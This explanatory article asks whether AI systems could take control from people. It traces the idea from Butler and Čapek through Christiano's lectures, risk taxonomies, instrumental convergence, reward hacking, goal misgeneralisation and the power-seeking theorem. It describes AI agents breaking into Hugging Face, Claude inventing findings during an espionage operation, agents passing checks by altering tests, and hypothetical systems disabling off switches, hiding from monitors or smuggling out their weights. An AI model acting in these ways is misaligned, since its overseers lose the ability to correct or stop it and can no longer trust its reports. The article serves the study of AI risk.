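# Could robots that surpass human abilities come to dominate people, and how seriously should we take the idea?

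## What would it mean for machines to dominate people?

A robot takeover, or artificial intelligence (AI) takeover, is a hypothetical future in which machines rather than people decide what happens in the world. Writers have described versions of it since the nineteenth century. In the 2020s, as AI spread from laboratories into ordinary work, governments and AI companies began to plan for it as a risk, though they disagree widely about how large the risk is.

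In this scenario, companies, armies and ministries hand more and more of their work to AI systems because the systems do it faster and more cheaply. The systems become better than people at nearly all of this work. Then either the systems act to get rid of human oversight, or people find that they cannot manage without them. In both cases, people can no longer decide large questions, such as whether a war goes on or who gets electricity, and they can no longer correct or switch off a system that does something they did not want.

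The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses almost the same list. It defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that its operators could not stop would meet this definition, but few people would say that it dominated humanity.

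Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses a much stricter definition. He presented it in Toronto in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, which Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) dates to 9 November 2026. In the text that Christiano and Wiblin published, a takeover means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. His examples of "anyone" were himself, a member of the audience and Donald Trump. Trump is the most revealing example because a president can currently stop the US military with an order. After a takeover in Christiano's sense, the office might still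 exist, but the order would have no effect.

This definition does not require metal bodies, hatred of people or mass death. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it, but he would call a takeover "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if everyone survived. He also judges the risk high within three years, though a reader can accept his definition and still think a takeover will never happen. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) used a looser definition, describing a takeover as AI overpowering governments and calling the shots "in a domain where humans previously had control". Read literally, that might include the loss of a single sector.

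Strictly, a robot is a machine with a body that senses and acts in the physical world. But when people talk about "robots taking over", they usually mean AI software as well, and most researchers mainly mean the software. Christiano lists drones and robots as one advantage that AI systems might have over people, alongside hacking, political persuasion and new weapons.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

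Two people can argue for an hour about whether machines will take over while picturing quite different endings.

Extinction, the simplest outcome to state, means that no people are left. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives it as the example of its most serious category, events that are "maximally severe and permanent".

Subjugation means that people live on but machines rule them, roughly as people rule farm animals. People's lives might be wretched or quite comfortable, but either way machines would control how they lived.

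People could permanently lose influence without machines ruling them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises an argument from 2025 that small, steady improvements in AI could wear away human influence over the economy and the state even if no system ever sought power. Institutions would stop responding to people because they no longer needed people's work or consent. This outcome does not fit Christiano's definition well because it does not require AI systems to have goals of their own, but the people living through it might notice little difference from being dominated by systems that do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls loss of control passive when people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, and active when systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight.

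Temporary loss of control is the only one of the four that has clearly happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, before people regained control. (An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools.) BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) reports Christiano's view that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms", and that much more powerful systems acting the same way might cause irreversible ones.

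The phrase "loss of control" covers all of this. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called it "poorly defined to date". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for a usable definition in the AI literature and then in defence, aviation and nuclear safety, but found none that policymakers could act on. It proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences, a "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent. These degrees classify events by how bad they are and how hard they are to undo, but do not distinguish extinction from subjugation.

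Whether a failure is temporary depends partly on the people it affects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that societies lose control of things all the time, and that recovery requires other systems able to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. For example, a hospital that can still work on paper can recover from a software failure that would paralyse a hospital that can't. So an incident that engineers contained within days is good evidence that AI systems can escape their limits, but weaker evidence about permanent outcomes, because those would also require every attempt at recovery to fail.

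### The idea since 1863

Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution four years earlier, and Butler applied it to levers, clocks and steam engines. He suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. People were therefore "creating our own successors", and would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. Butler's machines gain power without any wish to rule, because more people each day spend their lives tending them. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already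 begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, but the letter already describes domination through dependence, without hostile intent.

The word "robot" came from the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* dates from 1920 and premiered in Prague in early 1921 (Seton Hill University, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*). In the play (Čapek, 1923), a factory makes robots from artificial living matter rather than metal, as workers stripped of everything that does not help them work. Workmen revolt against these cheap competitors, and people arm the robots to put the workmen down. Governments then turn the robots into soldiers. Human births cease, and universities petition for limits on production, but shareholders refuse, while governments and manufacturers demand more robots. A scientist at the factory says nobody calls for a halt because "it's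 more convenient to get your work done by the Robots". The robots finally kill everyone except one builder.

Čapek thus added to the story both extinction and an account of why people who see the danger might fail to stop. His robots rebel after the scientist secretly alters the formula to make a few hundred of them more human. Radius, one of his more sensitive creations, announces, "I want to be master over people." Čapek later complained that critics dwelt too much on the robots, when he had been "much more interested in men".

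Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theory behind computers, saw the threat in machines' intelligence rather than their strength. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, he said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He thought people would still feel humbled as a species even if they could keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

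The part of *Can Digital Computers Think?* that has aged best is its reply to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing engine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine follows its orders, but denied that the people giving them must know what will result. A gardener can likewise grow a plant from seed without understanding germination.

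The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this as a reply to those who dismissed Butler by arguing that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it.

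Wiener himself worried that machines would act too fast and follow their instructions too literally. A machine may act faster than people can follow, so that they learn too late that they should have turned it off. It may also pursue exactly the purpose they gave it, even if that is not the one they had in mind. He imagined a factory where a computer maximizes the output of bottles, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He thought the same could happen with a machine trained on war games, if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted. Neither example involves an evil machine. Wiener also saw a contradiction in the wish for a clever servant, since "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

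Later writers mostly added reasons to expect the outcome soon. One was the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, gave several more in his popular book *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that economic incentives push firms to automate, that arms races push armies to give weapons more autonomy, and that machines that happen to change toward a "will to survive" are harder to turn off. He concluded that a takeover was almost inevitable. In the blurb, the publisher predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50. No robot had a cat's brain power by 2002, and the 50-year limit for the second prediction is 2047.

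John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, objected to Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game that it was the better player. Nothing in a chess program's workings corresponds to pride or generosity.

Films do this deliberately, giving machines motives that an audience recognises at once. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the machines of *The Terminator* (1984) fight people for reasons such as fear for their own survival. Researchers more often describe something like Wiener's factory, where the harm is a by-product of a system's pursuit of some other end. The two pictures overlap in that machines may see people as obstacles. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such subjects, includes "seeing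 humans as obstacles to be overcome" in a list of what the Hugging Face break-in lacked compared with a real takeover attempt. But a system could see people this way without being hostile to them, just as a builder can drain a pond without having anything against the frogs.

### How an AI agent comes to have goals

Even if nobody builds in a wish to rule, an AI system could acquire an unwanted goal through training. Christiano asked an audience in Toronto how people could end up in conflict with their own program: "We wrote some code, we ran that code." The code that engineers write for a current AI system is mostly a training procedure, and the system's behaviour comes out of the training.

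Wiener's checkers program shows the principle on a small scale. Its designers chose some features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and the program worked out from the record of past games how much weight to give each one. A modern system has billions or more of these weights, and nobody chooses its features either.

Training begins with text. The system is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. Engineers commonly measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. An automatic procedure then adjusts each weight, a number in the formula, slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to about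 1.39. The procedure repeats this over trillions of words. Programmers don't enter the capital of France, the rules of grammar, or how people plan, bargain and deceive, but the text contains many examples of each. The trained network can continue almost any piece of writing, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

The next stage of training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to introduce, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first network so that its answers score well with the second. According to BetaKit, Christiano told reporters that the method is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point. One reason is that people can only reward what they are able to judge.

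For work such as programming, developers can train a network using automated tests. The network attempts a problem many times, a checking program tests each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, two by solving the problem and one by altering the tests. If the checking program can't detect the difference, all three get the same reward and training reinforces all three. The developers wanted a system that solves problems, but they rewarded passing the tests. The method works as well as it does because attempts that pass have usually solved the problem.

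Tools turn the trained network into an agent. The network still only produces text, but a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, such as opening a file, searching for a page or running code. The program carries out each command, adds the result to the network's input, and runs the network again to get the next step. This loop can run for hours without a person reading any of the text.

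Developers give an agent its task in ordinary language, and they also write long descriptions of how it should behave and train it to match them. These texts influence the network much as other text does, but they are not rules that the machine must execute, like the lines of a payroll program. For the question of control, a goal can be defined as any result that the system's actions keep steering towards when circumstances change, though philosophers may doubt whether such a system has goals in the way a person does. Engineers can inspect every weight in a finished network, but they can't tell from the weights which results it will steer towards in a situation that training never covered, so they largely have to find out by testing.

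## How does this differ from people misusing machines?

If training can leave an AI system with a goal that nobody chose, the system can do harm that nobody wanted. Spies and criminals do harm in a more familiar way, by using AI to get something they want.

Misuse and AI takeover usually differ in who set the harmful goal, whether any person intended the harm, and whether that person or the system's operator could still stop it. In plain misuse, a person set the goal, meant the harm and could have stopped it. In an AI takeover, the systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them, though nobody need have intended the harm.

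The espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is misuse on all three counts. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, calls the group's link to China likely. The operators targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for writing and running programs, to search networks for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by its value to a spy.

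Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. But people chose the targets and wanted the data. They also had to approve each move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what to take, so they could have ended the operation by withholding approval. Anthropic stopped it from outside by banning the accounts.

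Claude had no plan of its own to spy on anyone. The operators told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have passwords that did not work. The spies were misusing Claude, and these malfunctions hindered them.

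By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target or wanted the break-in. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it received. This definition covers even minor cases, such as an agent that deletes a folder when its user asked only for a list of the contents. The user could switch that agent off.

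Machines can also cause harm that neither they nor any person intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) imagines an agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut.

### Where loss of control falls among the risks

More than 100 independent experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers published in February 2026. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers fraud and other crimes that use fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover both ordinary failures, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use and include damage to jobs and to people's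 ability to think and decide for themselves.

The categories group risks by cause rather than severity, so a takeover belongs with a chatbot's wrong answers, while cyberattacks fall in a different category. A chatbot that invents a court case and a system that disables its own monitoring are both doing something nobody asked them to do.

The definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires systems to operate "outside of anyone's control", with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. Machines that obey a dictator do not meet this definition, even if he uses them against his subjects, because he still controls them. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. Over-reliance on AI, which is part of the passive kind, is covered under systemic risks.

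The experts name three conditions for the active kind. Systems must be capable of undermining human control, must tend to use that capability harmfully, and must work somewhere that gives them the opportunity. The tendency might come from a person who designs or instructs a system to undermine control, but the experts describe misalignment as the more common worry. A misaligned system tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Nobody had set that goal, and it would have been impossible to spot while the coin stayed in the same place.

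Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead sort risks by who has the bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. In a mistake it is neither. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. This scheme separates the burnt-out power line from a takeover, which the international experts put in the same category. But it requires judging what a machine knows, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "know" very broadly, even for a system that has merely learned an instinctive bias.

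A third scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it arises before or after deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category. The international experts also warn that their categories overlap.

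### Cases that blur the line

A small group could use obedient AI to seize a state, which some researchers call an AI-enabled coup. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to hold the streets, police to make arrests and officials to keep the ministries running, and if enough of them refuse, it fails. If armed drones replaced the soldiers and software replaced the officials, the plotters would need far fewer people to cooperate. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adds that whoever commanded AI far superior to human minds might take control covertly, or manipulate a population into willingly accepting new leaders.

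This is misuse by the three questions, since people set the goal, meant it, and could stop. It also isn't a takeover in Christiano's sense, because a human is still in control. Everyone else in the country might find the difference hard to notice, because they couldn't vote out or disobey the ruler's machines any more than they could machines with their own goals.

A coup could also turn into a takeover by the systems used to carry it out. The plotters would have to put those systems in charge of weapons and police, and they could hardly use people to keep the systems in check after making themselves independent of people. If the systems then pursued other goals, the new ruler would be as helpless as his subjects. If the systems instead handed power to the plotters as instructed, that would be some evidence that they were obedient.

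Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing a system to do harm against the developer's intent. That definition covers a hacker with a subscription, but it doesn't cover the head of the company that built the system, who could order a coup without going against the developer's intent.

In another mixed case, a person deliberately gives an agent a destructive goal, such as wrecking as many hospital computers as it can and keeping copies of itself running. This starts as misuse, because a human chose the goal and intended the harm. It becomes loss of control if the copies reach machines the owner can't access and the owner can't stop them, much as someone who releases a computer worm can't call it back. People might do this out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI. The international experts add that some people who grow attached to AI systems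 may want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. How common such people are, and whether they could really direct future systems this way, remains very uncertain.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes this case more likely. Anyone can then run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily, and the developer can't recall it.

A machine can also recruit a person. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to help it smuggle its weights out of the company. Although the person means harm, the plan comes from the machine.

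The three questions work worst for a developer who knowingly deploys a system it can't correct. Nobody set a harmful goal or wants harm, so this is not misuse in the ordinary sense. But the developer knew of the risk, unlike an engineer surprised by an unforeseeable flaw. Criminal law calls it recklessness to knowingly take an unjustified risk without wanting the bad result, and a yes-or-no question about intent leaves no room for that category. If the system's goals turn out to be bad, the result is a loss of control for which a person is still to blame.

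This kind of recklessness does not require malice. Safeguards cost money and take time, and the international experts expect competition to tempt firms to cut them. Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the factors that worsen every category of AI risk.

### Why the remedies differ

Shah and colleagues propose different precautions against misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, they want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, they first try to train a system with the right goals, and then plan for failure by treating it as an untrusted insider. Restricting who can use a system won't protect against the system itself, just as a bank can't guard against a dishonest cashier by checking its customers more carefully. The table shows how the main measures they discuss apply to each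 danger.

| Measure | If a person means harm | If the system's own goals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users and restricting access | Keeps many dangerous people out | Does nothing, since honest users run the same system |
| Training the system to refuse harmful requests | Works until someone disguises the request | Does little, since nobody has made a harmful request |
| Guarding the weights against theft | Stops thieves from running their own copy | Helps if the system tries to copy itself elsewhere |
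| Monitoring | Can expose a malicious user | Can expose the system, unless it hides its actions from the monitor |
| Limiting what the system may do | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Better human oversight during training | Does little, and may produce a more useful tool for the wrong person | Addresses the cause |
| Repairing weak points in power grids and other vital systems | Makes attacks harder | Makes attacks harder |

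In the GTG-1002 case, the first safeguard against misuse failed and a later one partly made up for it. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators lied about who they were. The attack continued long enough for Anthropic to detect it and ban the accounts. Banning an account works when the account holder is the source of the danger. If Claude itself had been trying to get the data, banning a customer would not have removed the threat.

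The measures in both columns of the table don't guard against a reckless developer, because that developer would have to carry them out. Only someone else can provide the remedy, through law, liability or outside inspection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that legal liability for many harms from AI remains unclear, and that the firms responsible often don't bear the cost.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, can reduce the risk of a takeover by AI while increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse by people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider what would happen if developers built an AI far more capable than people and made it do exactly what its operators wanted. An operator who wanted to be a dictator would then have the means. The same operator could not carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that did not reliably follow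 orders. They think many current alignment methods plausibly raise the risk of misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim that reducing one of the two risks must always increase the other. In principle, developers could build a system that would help a hospital but refuse to help a coup, and Claude's refusals are a modest step in that direction. The difficulty is who decides when the system should refuse. A system that always defers to its operators will serve bad ones, but if it overrides them on its own judgement, they can't correct it when that judgement is wrong, and people would need to be able to correct it to prevent a takeover. So they put much of their hope in measures outside the system's goals, especially good governance and technical limits on what it can do.

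### Is human misuse the greater danger?

Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, told ABC News in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that he had not yet seen a compelling argument for how an existential catastrophe could materially happen. He found it "more plausible" that a malevolent person would ask an AI system how to make a biological weapon and then release the weapon. He also doubted that a model could improve itself beyond human control, because chips and good data are scarce.

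Experience so far supports him. The Malpedia catalogue of malicious software links 37 GTG labels to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 alone. Veiga's article mentions blocked attempts at cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The evidence about takeovers, by contrast, comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

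However, a count of past cases will always show more misuse than takeovers, because nobody would be able to count a completed takeover. Das's point about scarce chips is a reason to doubt that a machine could race ahead by improving itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a developer could spend years building a very capable system and then be unable to correct it. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that he finds the loss-of-control scenario plausible, though he too was unsure whether self-improvement would work. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology worried that next time, vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

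Das could be right that misuse is more likely and still underrate takeover, because misuse is one way a takeover might start. Grey and Segerie note that people who corrupt a system's training can leave it misaligned. Plotters in a coup would also give their machines the powers that a misaligned system would need to take over.

Fear of misuse can also lead people to lose control of machines, even if no misuse takes place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, start from the belief that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate the others. A government that expects a rival to use superintelligence this way has a reason to build it first and to skip safety work that would cause delays. It might then win the race with a system it can't control.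 Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it.

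## Why would a machine seek power over people?

A country that won such a race with a system it couldn't control might still avoid harm if the system had no use for power. But according to the usual argument, a machine might seek power even though engineers don't set out to build machines that want to rule, because power helps with almost any other aim.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated this in a 2019 book with a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because the fastest way to find a cure is to test its millions of candidate compounds on human beings. It takes control of people's bodies because they are useful for a goal that almost everybody shares, not because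 it hates anyone.

A machine might seek control of people as an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several such goals. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm to themselves, and acquire resources. He concluded that even a system with a harmless goal would need careful design.

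The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012, under the name of instrumental convergence. According to his definition, certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A system that designs bridges and a system that proves theorems have different final goals, but both need electricity and computing power, and neither can finish its work after someone has switched it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes both Bostrom's definition and Russell's cancer example to criticise the argument they support.

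Protecting one's own goals is the least obvious item on Omohundro's list. The usual reason for including it is that a system that wants to make paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if someone changes what it wants. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to do what its goals require, since it no longer has that goal. That seems right after the change, but a system that plans ahead decides before it, while it still wants paperclips and so has a reason to prevent the change.

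### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two were linked in human evolution because intelligence helped violent primates gain rank and reproduce. But Zador and LeCun think intelligence is only a means to an end, and no more creates a desire for dominance than horns do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it and so had no need to develop one. Zador and LeCun add that highly intelligent female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

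This is a good reply to films in which a computer wakes up and fights for its life, but a weaker one to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on instincts. Russell had already explained why in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), where he also dismissed Hollywood's evil machines as silly. He imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Although nobody gave it a wish to survive, it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead.

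Bostrom shares Zador and LeCun's premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarises his "orthogonality thesis" as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. Zador and LeCun infer that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, while Bostrom infers that a very intelligent machine might have almost any goal, including one that nobody chose. So they disagree about how reliably people can set a machine's goals.

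Russell's robot is also dangerous because it cares about nothing except coffee. A human assistant on the same errand would stop to let an ambulance pass. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* gives a reason to expect machines more like the assistant. It compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because developers decide which systems "reproduce" and prefer friendly, obedient ones. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, believes instead that competition between developers is already exposing AI systems to natural selection. The comparison with domestication is fair as long as developers can see what they are selecting. A dog breeder can watch an animal for years, but AI developers select largely on test results, and a system can get good results for the wrong reasons.

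### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

A powerful system that wanted exactly what people want would do little harm. The argument therefore depends on how a system could come to want something else, and researchers usually give two explanations.

In reward mis-specification, developers reward something other than what they intended. In a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers wanted the agent to race, but its reward was the game score, which also rose when the boat picked up bonus items. As *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* retells it, the boat spun in circles collecting these items instead of following the track. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

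Each agent did very well at what its designers had actually rewarded, so neither was malfunctioning. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it still happens with far more capable systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces it from the boat to deliberate cheating on tests and then to coordinated cyberattacks. MIRI has warned for many years that AI could wipe out humanity, so it isn't a neutral observer. But it reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often, and claims only that they do it in more sophisticated ways.

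In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal even though its developers reward the right thing. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

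The effect is hard to measure because an agent that ignores a coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59 per cent of levels with random placement, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Small changes to the training largely fixed the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

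However, developers have to know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Because the target in training was always both yellow and a line, the agent could have learned to seek either the colour or the shape. The researchers could discover which it had learned only by testing it with the two features on separate objects.

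Another of their experiments comes closer to power-seeking. An agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless and the delay could only hurt its performance. It had come to treat the keys as an end rather than a means. The same could presumably happen with money or computing power, and a system might then seek resources even when it had no further use for them.

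Langosco and colleagues think a capable agent with the wrong goal might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use all its skill to bring about a bad result rather than just causing accidents. However, the agents in their experiments were very small networks playing arcade games, and the most serious failure was missing a coin.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether the argument for convergence is more than a projection of human motives onto machines. They used a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states that the world can be in and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets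 how much later rewards count. An optimal agent always acts to get the largest possible total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, suppose that the agent has some particular reward function and work out the best total it could achieve from that state. Then do the same for all the other reward functions it might have, and take the average. With two adjustments, this gives

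Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the best achievable total starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves out what the agent gets merely for being where it already is. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either stay on or let people switch it off. Switching off leads to one permanent outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose between two other permanent outcomes, A and B. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we model its goals by drawing a reward for each of the three outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent will want to stay on if the best outcome is A or B, which has probability 2/3.

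If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of two, the probability of staying on is n/(n + 1), which reaches 90 per cent with nine outcomes and 99 per cent with 99. If the rewards come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the switched-on state with two outcomes has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This power matches the probability of staying on only because the distribution is uniform, while the probability is 2/3 for any continuous distribution.

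The theorem itself doesn't require independent draws. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many versions favour each action. With rewards of 9, 5 and 1, the example has six versions.

| Reward for being off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | Switch off |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Switch off |
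| 5 | 9 | 1 | Stay on |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Stay on |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Stay on |

Staying on is the better choice in four of the six shuffled versions, and the same would be true for any other three different numbers. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another, at least as many shuffled versions favour the action with more possibilities as favour the other. This is precisely what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

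"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the game Pac-Man as an example, with an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. If the player goes left and a ghost catches it, the game ends in a single state that never changes. If it goes elsewhere, it can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with Pac-Man's real scoring.

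"Power" here means having options available, which is milder than its ordinary meaning. Turner and colleagues note that optimal agents crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave them fewer options, so even this kind of care counts as seeking power.

An optimal agent sometimes passes up the option that would give it the most power. In an example from Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3. Gaining power can be a detour, just as a traveller who only wants to reach the next village gains nothing by first going to a railway junction with trains to everywhere.

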